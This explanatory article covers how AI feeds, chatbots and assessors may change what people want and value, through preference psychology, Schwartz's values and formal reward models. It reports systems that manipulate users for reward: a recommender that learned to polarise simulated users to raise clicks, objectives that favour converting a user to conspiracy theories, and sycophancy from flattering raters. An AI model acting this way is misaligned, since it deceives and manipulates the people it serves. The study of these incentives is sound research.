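# How AI assistants, recommenders and assessors affect what people want and how they compete for status

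## What preferences and status are, and how AI comes to influence them

AI systems now pick the posts in social media feeds, answer requests for advice, and score job applications and school essays. Researchers in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy study whether this changes what people want and value. Some also study status, which is how highly others regard a person compared with other people. Status is itself something people want, and a system that ranks or praises them can directly affect it.

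Suppose a company offers a woman a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay where they are. She asks a chatbot what she should consider. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) give this example in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They observe that the chatbot can set out both sides and leave the decision to her, yet still spend most of its answer on her career.

The conversation might change her beliefs, for example if she learns that rents in the new city would take most of the raise. It might change her preferences, so that she cares more about seniority and less about her partner's wishes even though her beliefs stay the same. Or it might change only her behaviour, for example if the chatbot drafts an acceptance letter and she sends it to meet that evening's deadline, although she would still rather stay.

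Decision theory separates these with a formula. A person choosing among actions picks the one with the highest value of

Σ p(outcome | action) × u(outcome),

where p stands for her beliefs about what each action leads to, u for how much she wants each outcome, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. News about rents changes p. It can reverse her ranking of the two jobs and leave u alone, so it is not a preference shift in the sense that matters here, which is a change in what she wants with the facts held fixed. An observer sees only the action, and her taking the job could follow from a change in any of the three.

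*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of preference: momentary wants, goals that serve as means to something else, long-term commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A value in this sense is a general goal, such as achievement or care for others, that guides choices across many situations; an attitude to one job offer is much narrower. As Rahman and colleagues explain, a person's overall order of values usually changes over years, but the values that matter to her during a single decision depend on the context, and these best predict what she chooses. A chatbot could therefore sway her decision about the job without changing her overall values much.

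### How people construct preferences

Experiments since the late 1960s suggest that people often work out what they prefer when someone asks, and that the way of asking affects the result. Traditional economic theories of choice make the simpler assumption that people already have a ranking in their heads and that their choices only reveal it.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the best-known demonstration, which he and fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Players saw pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and players choosing between them split about evenly. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet,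 about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

People seem to focus on the sums of money when they price a bet and on the odds when they choose between bets. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced the money prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Another experiment tested whether people had circular preferences, ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. Only 10% of the reversals fitted that pattern, and the rest came from the mismatch between pricing and choosing.

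The economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen objections to the result, designed a study to address them, and found the reversals again. Later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can arrive at consistent preferences if they practise and if inconsistency costs them money, but hardly anyone gets that kind of practice at deciding whether to move city for a job.

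However, outside influence does not change every part of a preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, so they knew how the products ranked but had little idea how much to pay. The effect on amounts is well known but not firmly established, since other researchers did not find it when they tried to shift the price of wine this way in a large sample.

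Choosing between things may also change how much people like them. In the standard experiment, described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's tends to go down. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn that this design has a serious flaw, which other researchers had already pointed out. Because ratings are rough, someone who gives two items the same score may have liked one slightly better all along, and may choose it and later rate it higher for that reason, without any change in taste.

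*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a jam tasting in which experimenters secretly switched the jars and participants then justified a choice they had never made. People seem to infer their reasons partly from what they believe they chose. If so, a woman who sends an acceptance letter that a chatbot wrote may later see it as evidence of her own ambition. The jam study does not test that, but it makes it easy to imagine how behaviour could shape preferences.

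This makes preference shifts hard to measure. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot changed people's priorities will normally question them before and after they use it, but the first round of questions may prompt them to make up their minds about things they had never considered. Kanwal and Tran even call asking an intervention in its own right.

*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner, Miles et al., 2016) pooled 116 tests and found that asking people what they intend to do shifts what they then do by about 0.24 standard deviations, a small effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues et al., 2020) found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations across 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people. In the six trials whose plans the researchers had registered in advance, the estimate was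 −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results suggest that asking questions has little effect on behaviours such as vaccination and drinking, but it may affect questionnaire answers more, because an answer on a form is much easier to change than a habit.

The usual remedy is a control group that answers the same questions without using the chatbot. Researchers subtract the control group's change from the chatbot group's change, which removes any effect the questions had on both groups. This fails only if answering the questions changes the chatbot's effect, for instance if people who have just filled in a form about ambition steer the conversation towards it.

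### Schwartz's circle of values

Researchers need a way to classify values before they can describe how someone's values have changed. The most widely used classification comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) lists ten basic values that he thinks people in all cultures recognise, and sorts them into four broader groups. He arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict.

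| Group | Main values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. The conflicts between values come from practical life. Schwartz points out in *Basic Human Values* that seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others who need it, but goes well with seeking authority over them. The circle can also be divided into values with a personal focus (self-enhancement and openness to change) and values with a social focus (the other two groups). The woman with the job offer is roughly deciding between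 these two sides.

Achievement and power are the values that concern status. Both involve social esteem, but achievement is about showing success in particular dealings with people, while power is about holding a dominant position in society at large. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided the circle into nineteen narrower values. They limited achievement to the wish to be judged successful by others. They split power into control over people and control over resources, and moved concern with prestige and public image into a separate value called face, on the border between power and security.

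This version's questionnaire consists of 57 one-line portraits, three for each value, such as "He wants people to admire his achievements". Respondents mark how much the person resembles them, usually from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Only one portrait in the 2012 version mentions status by name, and Schwartz and colleagues dropped it, along with some others, from their main analyses because the data fitted better without it. Rahman and colleagues, who used a revised version to look for shifts in values after conversations with chatbots, counted achievement and both kinds of power as self-enhancement and left out face. A rise in that score therefore means that people put more weight on success and power. The score does not measure how much they fear losing face or what standing they have.

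Researchers then subtract each person's average mark from all of her scores, because some people mark everything high and others mark everything low. Someone who answers 5 throughout then gets the same scores as someone who answers 3 throughout, which is appropriate if the aim is to learn what each person ranks above what. The drawback is that the scores depend on one another, so when the score for one group of values rises, another has to fall, even if the person cares about that other group as much as before. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers object to the practice, and repeats its own tests with the raw marks as a check.

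The evidence for the circle is broad but uneven. Schwartz reports support for it in samples from 67 nations. The nineteen-value version is based on data from 6,059 people in ten countries, most of them university students whom the researchers could easily reach. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts to validate the theory in China have given inconsistent results.

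### Status, prestige and positional goods

Wanting status is one of a person's values, but whether they have it depends on other people. Cheng et al. (2013) treat hierarchy as a ranking on some dimension a group cares about, and note that those near the top tend to have more than their share of influence over the rest.

People can gain status through prestige or dominance. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), define prestige as deference that others give freely, and dominance as rank that rests on force or the threat of it. They explain prestige as a product of how people learn. People who can identify and copy the most successful members of a group do better than people who copy at random. Copying works best at close quarters, so learners flatter and defer to the people they want to copy to gain access to them. Newcomers can then see who receives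 the most deference and start by copying that person. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, similarly distinguishes status gained through aggression and intimidation from status gained through competence or usefulness to others.

Not everyone accepts both routes. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes conflict theories on which status depends only on the power to harm others, so that being valuable to the group is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The two-route account combines that view with the competing one, and researchers still use it. For example, *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to social networks in rural Colombia.

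For everyday AI, prestige is probably the more relevant of the two. A chatbot can help someone become more competent or just look more competent. It can also flatter her. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, flattery is informative because a learner has chosen this person over others. A chatbot that praises everyone makes no such choice, so its praise may change what she believes about her standing without changing the standing itself.

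A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in the 1970s. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) created a purely positional good in the laboratory: digital decals that participants could buy with money they had earned, that their peers could see, and that had no other use. Most real goods are only partly positional. A new job's salary pays the rent whatever the neighbours earn, but its senior title is worth less if everyone else gets one too. Economists model competition for positional goods as a race because the value of these goods depends on what others have.

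### Recommenders, assistants and assessors

AI systems reach people's preferences and standing in three roles, and companies train them for each in different ways.

A recommender selects or ranks what a person sees. In a typical social media feed, a model predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, watch it to the end, like it or reply. The company gives each action a weight, adds up the weighted probabilities for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Engineers call these actions engagement, and the model learns to predict them from records of what users did before. Many companies add other signals, such as answers to satisfaction surveys. Still, most of the data is about behaviour, which doesn't directly show what users would want on reflection. If people partly construct their preferences as they choose, the data also reflect tastes that the feed helped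 to form.

An assistant is a conversational system, such as the chatbot in the case of the job offer. Developers first train a large language model to predict text. Then, in one common method, they show human raters pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. From these verdicts they train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

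1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance approaches certainty as A's score rises further above the other. Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. They also train it using written principles and tasks with answers that a computer can check. Training on approval rewards whatever raters like, and people often like agreement. This is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts warrant.

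Advice of this kind can affect epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs and value judgements by her own reasoning. The woman might choose the new city because the chatbot raised a consideration that she then tested against her own experience, or because the chatbot sounded sure and she was tired. A questionnaire about her values could give the same score in both cases, because it wouldn't measure how she reached her view.

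An AI assessor scores or ranks people or their work, such as essays, job applications and recorded interviews. Developers may train it on grades and hiring decisions that people made earlier, or give a language model a list of criteria to apply. It need not interact with the people it scores, because it influences them through what employers and teachers do with the results. It can therefore change someone's actual status, whereas a flattering chatbot changes only what that person believes their status is.

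Behaviour is likely to adapt first. An applicant who hears that software will read her letter may rewrite it for the software without changing what she wants. Values could change later. Schwartz reports that people usually come to care more about what they can attain and less about what they cannot, but that the reverse is true of power and security, which become more important to people when something blocks them. This pattern predicts that some people would care more about power if software made promotion harder to get.

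## Mathematical models of AI systems that change what users want

A system can change people's tastes without its developers intending it. Developers train many systems to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward often comes from users' clicks, ratings or approval. If a system can also affect what users click on or approve of, it may be able to collect more reward by changing them. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when doing so would collect the most reward. The users in these models are invented, so the models can show what a training objective rewards, but not how easily real people change.

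### A decision process with a changeable person

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the system receives a reward. For a music app, the state might be the songs a user has played so far, the action might be playing the next song, and the reward might be 1 if she listens to the end. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that search for such a policy by trial and error.

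In the standard version, the rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- S, the possible states s of the outside world
- Θ, the cognitive states θ that the person might be in
- A, the actions a open to the system
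- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action moves the world to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the reward that the person would give to that step when in cognitive state θ

T covers θ as well as s, so the system's actions can change the person. The reward also depends on θ, so different versions of the same person can score the same event differently. Each version can also score what happens while θ has a different value, much as a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should do when she is drunk.

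θ covers more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues put into it anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. For the woman with the job offer, learning about rents and acquiring a taste for seniority would both count as changes in θ, although only the new taste is a preference shift. The authors think it would be better to model beliefs separately but expect that to be very hard in practice. Their examples also involve one person at a time, whose scores never depend on how he compares with anyone else, so status plays no part in them.

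Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through, relative to that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences her. This definition is broad, since it includes changes that are only side effects of earning the reward. It also requires a do-nothing option, which is hard to define for a news feed because the feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing in their feed example, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

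### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He would score the two actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
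| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

An obvious way to add up the scores is to let Bob judge each step by the outlook he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the total the real-time reward:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where θₜ is his outlook at step t. Suppose he starts with his original outlook and the horizon is H steps. If the system does nothing throughout, the total is 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the original Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and the converted Bob scores the other H − 1 at 100 each, which makes 100H − 200.

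| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, even though he is strongly opposed to being converted at the start. Recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning have roughly the objective that leads to this policy, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

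Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward only once, when it makes the change, and gains reward at every later step.

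Choosing different numbers may not avoid the result. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 could grow with the time he would spend as one. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on like this forever.

Another example in the paper's appendix is a stronger objection to the real-time objective, because the person prefers to be left alone by the same margin before and after the change. Before it, they give 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After it, they give 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing them once and then stopping gives 0 + 25 = 25. The system gets a higher total by making the person rate everything higher. Researchers correct for people who give high ratings to everything when they score Schwartz's questionnaire, but a system that adds up raw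 scores does not.

### Optimising for the person as he was

A natural remedy is to judge every step by the outlook the person had at the start:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀).

The original Bob assigns a reward of 10 to each step of inaction and −100 to each exposure, so the system now leaves him alone no matter how long the horizon is. Developers may come close to using this objective when they fit a reward model to a user's preferences once and then train the system against that fixed model.

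But the remedy protects whatever outlook Bob has when the developers measure his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If some chance event then restored his earlier outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again periodically might not free him, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, they argue that a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

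Although this objective ignores changes in preferences, it can still cause them, and can even push people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. Judged by his current preferences, an assistant should push him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would score each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his earlier scores.

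### Two stories with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best as judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his converted self wants it to always show them. If all the selves a person could become agreed on a best policy, that policy would be the natural choice.

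The numbers in Bob's case also fit a second example, in which Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the changed person in Diana's case but with the unchanged person in Bob's. No formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

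One reply is that the numbers must leave something out, such as how each change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that anyone could learn all the relevant facts from people and encode them in a reward function. Which self should count is a question for moral philosophy.

The paper includes a proof that, once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be turned back into an ordinary Markov decision process by treating θ as part of the state, but this doesn't help anyone choose the objective.

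### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The table shows the effect of each on Bob, assuming that he starts with his original outlook and that the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | What counts | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's evaluation at each step | Converts him | Favours turning people into selves that give higher scores |
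| Final reward | The evaluation the person ends up with | Converts him | Ignores any objection the person had before the change |
| Initial reward | The evaluation the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Causes lock-in and can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would alone |
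| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with any influence on θ ruled out | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's evaluation of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Allows quick forms of influence and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the developer considers correct | Depends on the evaluation chosen | Someone has to choose it |
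| ParetoUD | Every reachable self's evaluation, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive of these objectives. Even with a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores 100, because the converted Bob judges the result, while leaving him alone scores 10. The natural shifts objective gives a bad result for the would-be poet. Without the assistant, he would never take up poetry and so never lose his ambition. The objective therefore judges every step by that ambition, and the assistant pushes him into poetry, a life he will hate. Using a privileged evaluation can give the same bad result if that evaluation is the ambitious one.

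The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if every reachable self rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that qualify, the developer picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both of them, like Taylor now, prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them.

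Agreement like Taylor's may be rare. ParetoUD protects Bob because his original self rates any exposure below inaction, but it also leaves Diana on the couch because her tired self rates any nudge below inaction. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for five small examples and marked the ones they thought undesirable. Only ParetoUD and the constrained real-time objective produced no policies marked undesirable, but the constrained objective did nothing in all five examples and ParetoUD did nothing in four. Inaction would be a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people in ways they welcome.

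The examples are tiny and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would in practice.

### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Carroll and colleagues calculated the best policies directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find this kind of strategy by itself. They first reported the work in 2021.

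The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time. It chose each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned one point per click. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user started at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the other two kinds. The recommender had no access to these probabilities, only to counts of the posts it had shown from each source and the clicks they had received.

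The researchers then gave the recommender a way to change its users. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the corresponding way, and centrists did not react. The researchers based these reactions on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing posts from the other side can make people more polarised.

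The recommender was trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. The training population had five users: one strong and one moderate user on each side, and one centrist.

The recommender learned a three-phase policy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. For the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whose tastes it could not change, mainly got posts that matched them. The same phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

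As in Bob's case, the loss comes first and the gain later. Suppose seven right-wing posts were enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. Those seven posts would bring in 0.7 clicks on average and the remaining 23, all left-wing, would bring in about 17, for a total of about 18. Showing 30 left-wing posts to an unchanged user would bring in only 12.

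Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned about as many clicks as the learned policy. They conclude that safer policies could have done nearly as well, but that Q-learning repeatedly learned the manipulative one. However, the simpler recommender was not entirely safe either, because about a third of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side and polarised users too.

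The simulation measures behaviour (clicks on political posts), and the researchers treat the click probabilities as the user's preferences. They built in a dependable polarising effect. They also chose simple Q-learning over the neural-network versions that large platforms are more likely to use, because the simple form is certain to find the best policy eventually. Given these choices, it is unsurprising that the recommender exploited the effect. The study's contribution is to show that a recommender can do this using only counts of posts and clicks, without an explicit model of anyone's opinions or an instruction to change them.

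Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test for whether a recommender exploits its ability to change users' preferences, which they call user tampering. The test compares the recommender's policy with the policy that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the original policy exploits user tampering. A researcher can run this comparison in a simulation, where she can switch the effect off, but not on a live platform.

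They also discuss a possible fix, in which developers build an explicit model of what a user likes and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user really does. Changing her preferences would then not increase the recommender's reward. But if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own, the recommender would keep showing her very little about politics, because the model would be out of date.

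### Assistants anchored to a user's past values

Out-of-date pictures of users are also the subject of a model by three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine a society in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values from past conversations. They represent a user's values as a list of numbers V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would serve the user best in current conditions as E. The assistant updates its picture at each step by taking a weighted average:

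M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

The learning rate λ is near 1 if the assistant keeps up with the user and near 0 if it relies on old data. The user's values change too:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + the effects of friends and of random exploration.

The term with w represents what the user learns from her own experience. The term with α represents how the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but acknowledges that the name is unusual and that α could also be seen as a kind of influence. "Anchoring strength" is a better description.

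When conditions drift at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With the paper's default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for λ, a user lags by 20 steps' worth of drift when her assistant has no pull on her. The lag doubles to 40 steps' worth at an anchoring strength of 0.1 and reaches 120 at 0.5. A faster learning rate counteracts stronger anchoring. With anchoring still at 0.5, raising the learning rate λ to 0.5 brings the lag back down to 40.

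The mismatch between the user and the assistant's picture of her settles at v / λ, which doesn't depend on anchoring strength. In the model, people use their assistants less when they notice a mismatch. A strongly anchored assistant holds its user further back without increasing the mismatch, so she has no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that sycophancy would make it worse by hiding part of the mismatch.

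The paper also simulates sudden shocks, in which the best values change abruptly. Recovery took longer with stronger anchoring, and was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, with a shock at step 30, a weakly anchored population (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while a strongly anchored one (α = 0.5), which the paper calls trapped, remained far from the new best values.

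That may be too strong, because in the basic equations a user whose conditions stay fixed after the shock always catches up eventually, as the assistant's picture of her slowly adjusts to her changes. At the default settings, her remaining distance from the new optimum eventually halves about every 30 steps with weak anchoring and about every 90 with strong anchoring, compared with 14 for a user whose assistant has no pull. A run that stops 120 steps after the shock is too short to distinguish a very slow recovery from none. In this basic model, lock-in is therefore better understood as a long delay, whereas a system optimising Bob's initial preferences would hold him in place for as long as it ran.

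The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence on the user when her values don't suit her circumstances. In the model, this wasn't enough if the assistant kept learning slowly, because its outdated picture of the user pulled her values back once its influence increased again. Making the assistant also learn faster while its influence was reduced solved the problem. However, the assistant would need to know how far the user's values were from the best ones for her circumstances, and the paper acknowledges that a real assistant could only estimate this from indirect signs.

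Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, under steady drift, more anchoring always leaves users worse off. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because anchoring does little except pull people towards their past, and people do well only by keeping up with change. They point out that the same pull might protect people if society were drifting towards something terrible, such as the erosion of human rights. The model also assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show that they do. Its most useful result is probably the one about learning rates, which suggests that an influential assistant does less harm if its picture of the user is recent.

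### Whether short horizons solve the problem

One objection to the examples of Bob and the polarised users is that most companies don't train systems to plan ahead like this. A typical feed ranks posts by what the user is likely to do next, and developers often train assistants on judgments of single answers. Training systems to look only one step ahead may not reward them for changing what users want.

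A short planning horizon prevents influence that is slow or that lowers reward at first. With a horizon of one or two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward doesn't influence Bob. A system also can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training only considers rewards up to five steps ahead.

But some influence increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned with the feed later. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, and one with a longer horizon avoids it because the later loss of trust lowers its total reward. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its feed addictive, which takes more than one step.

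There may be no safe horizon length in between. In another of their constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not optimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not optimal again from sixteen on. A developer who lengthened the horizon from three steps to ten to eliminate clickbait would introduce this other kind of influence.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks, because one that chooses a single item at a time can still be optimizing for the long run. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. That prediction depends on which videos the system will show afterwards, and engineers regularly retrain such systems on data that the latest version produced. Each round of retraining measures how well the current policy does over the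 whole session, and the next version improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to a textbook method of reinforcement learning, which converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, noisy predictions, changes in users and videos, and filtering for variety could all weaken the effect, but as of 2024 nobody had studied by how much.

With assistants, the timing of the judgement matters more than the horizon. People compare two answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken the standard method of training on human comparisons to the final reward objective, which rewards the system for converting Bob even in a single step. They suggest that sycophancy fits this pattern, since an answer can win the comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative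 or hiding information. The incentive is to influence the raters, who are often not the people who later use the assistant. It applies to users directly if the company also trains the assistant on users' ratings of its answers.

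## Arguments about which influences on a person's preferences are wrong

Many people judge Bob's case and Diana's differently, even though the numbers are the same. The fact that preferences changed can't explain this, because teachers, friends and advertisers also change what people want, and a teacher who leaves a student with a taste for mathematics has usually done her a favour. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) adopt a relational view of the self, on which people's preferences arise through their dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools. If that is right, nobody's preferences are free of outside influence.

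Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other ways to tell acceptable influence from wrongful influence. Some would protect the preferences a person already has, and others would allow any change she would endorse on reflection. A third group judges a change by how it came about, and a fourth accepts that AI systems will influence people and tries to set limits on that influence.

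An imaginary case shows the differences. Suppose the woman with the job offer keeps using her chatbot for two years. It tends to begin with how each option would affect her career, and it responds more warmly to plans that lead to promotion. Nothing it tells her is false. By the end, whether or not her status has changed, she cares much more about achievement and power than she used to, sees less of her partner, and is glad of the change.

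### Protecting the preferences a person already has

The main argument for protecting existing preferences is that the woman went to the chatbot for help with goals she already had, and the company that runs it had no authority to give her new ones. Protecting those preferences also means the company cannot defend itself by pointing out how pleased she is now.

A rule against all changes to people's preferences would forbid too much, including changes people ask a system to make. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many of these changes are good. They also object to some researchers' proposal to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, because a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative,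 although it would be useless if it had no effect on them.

The rule can also protect preferences that a person has outgrown. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, although he never decided that poetry mattered less than he had thought. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does.

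His other example is a man who spends fifty years wanting to help save Venice and paying into a fund for it, and then loses interest. If how much a desire counted depended only on its strength and how long it lasted, those fifty years could outweigh the few he has left, and he would have to keep paying even though he would never want to help save Venice again.

Parfit uses these examples against a theory of self-interest, but they are an equal problem for an assistant that holds people to their old preferences. However, nobody tried to make the young Parfit give up poetry. Someone can agree that the woman's old preferences no longer bind her and still object to how she lost them.

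### Changes that a person would endorse

Another approach is to ask what a person thinks of her own wants. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires should guide one's actions. AI researchers use the similar term meta-preference for a preference about one's own preferences.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give everyday examples of preferences about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms, and preventing him from acquiring it would go against what he wants.

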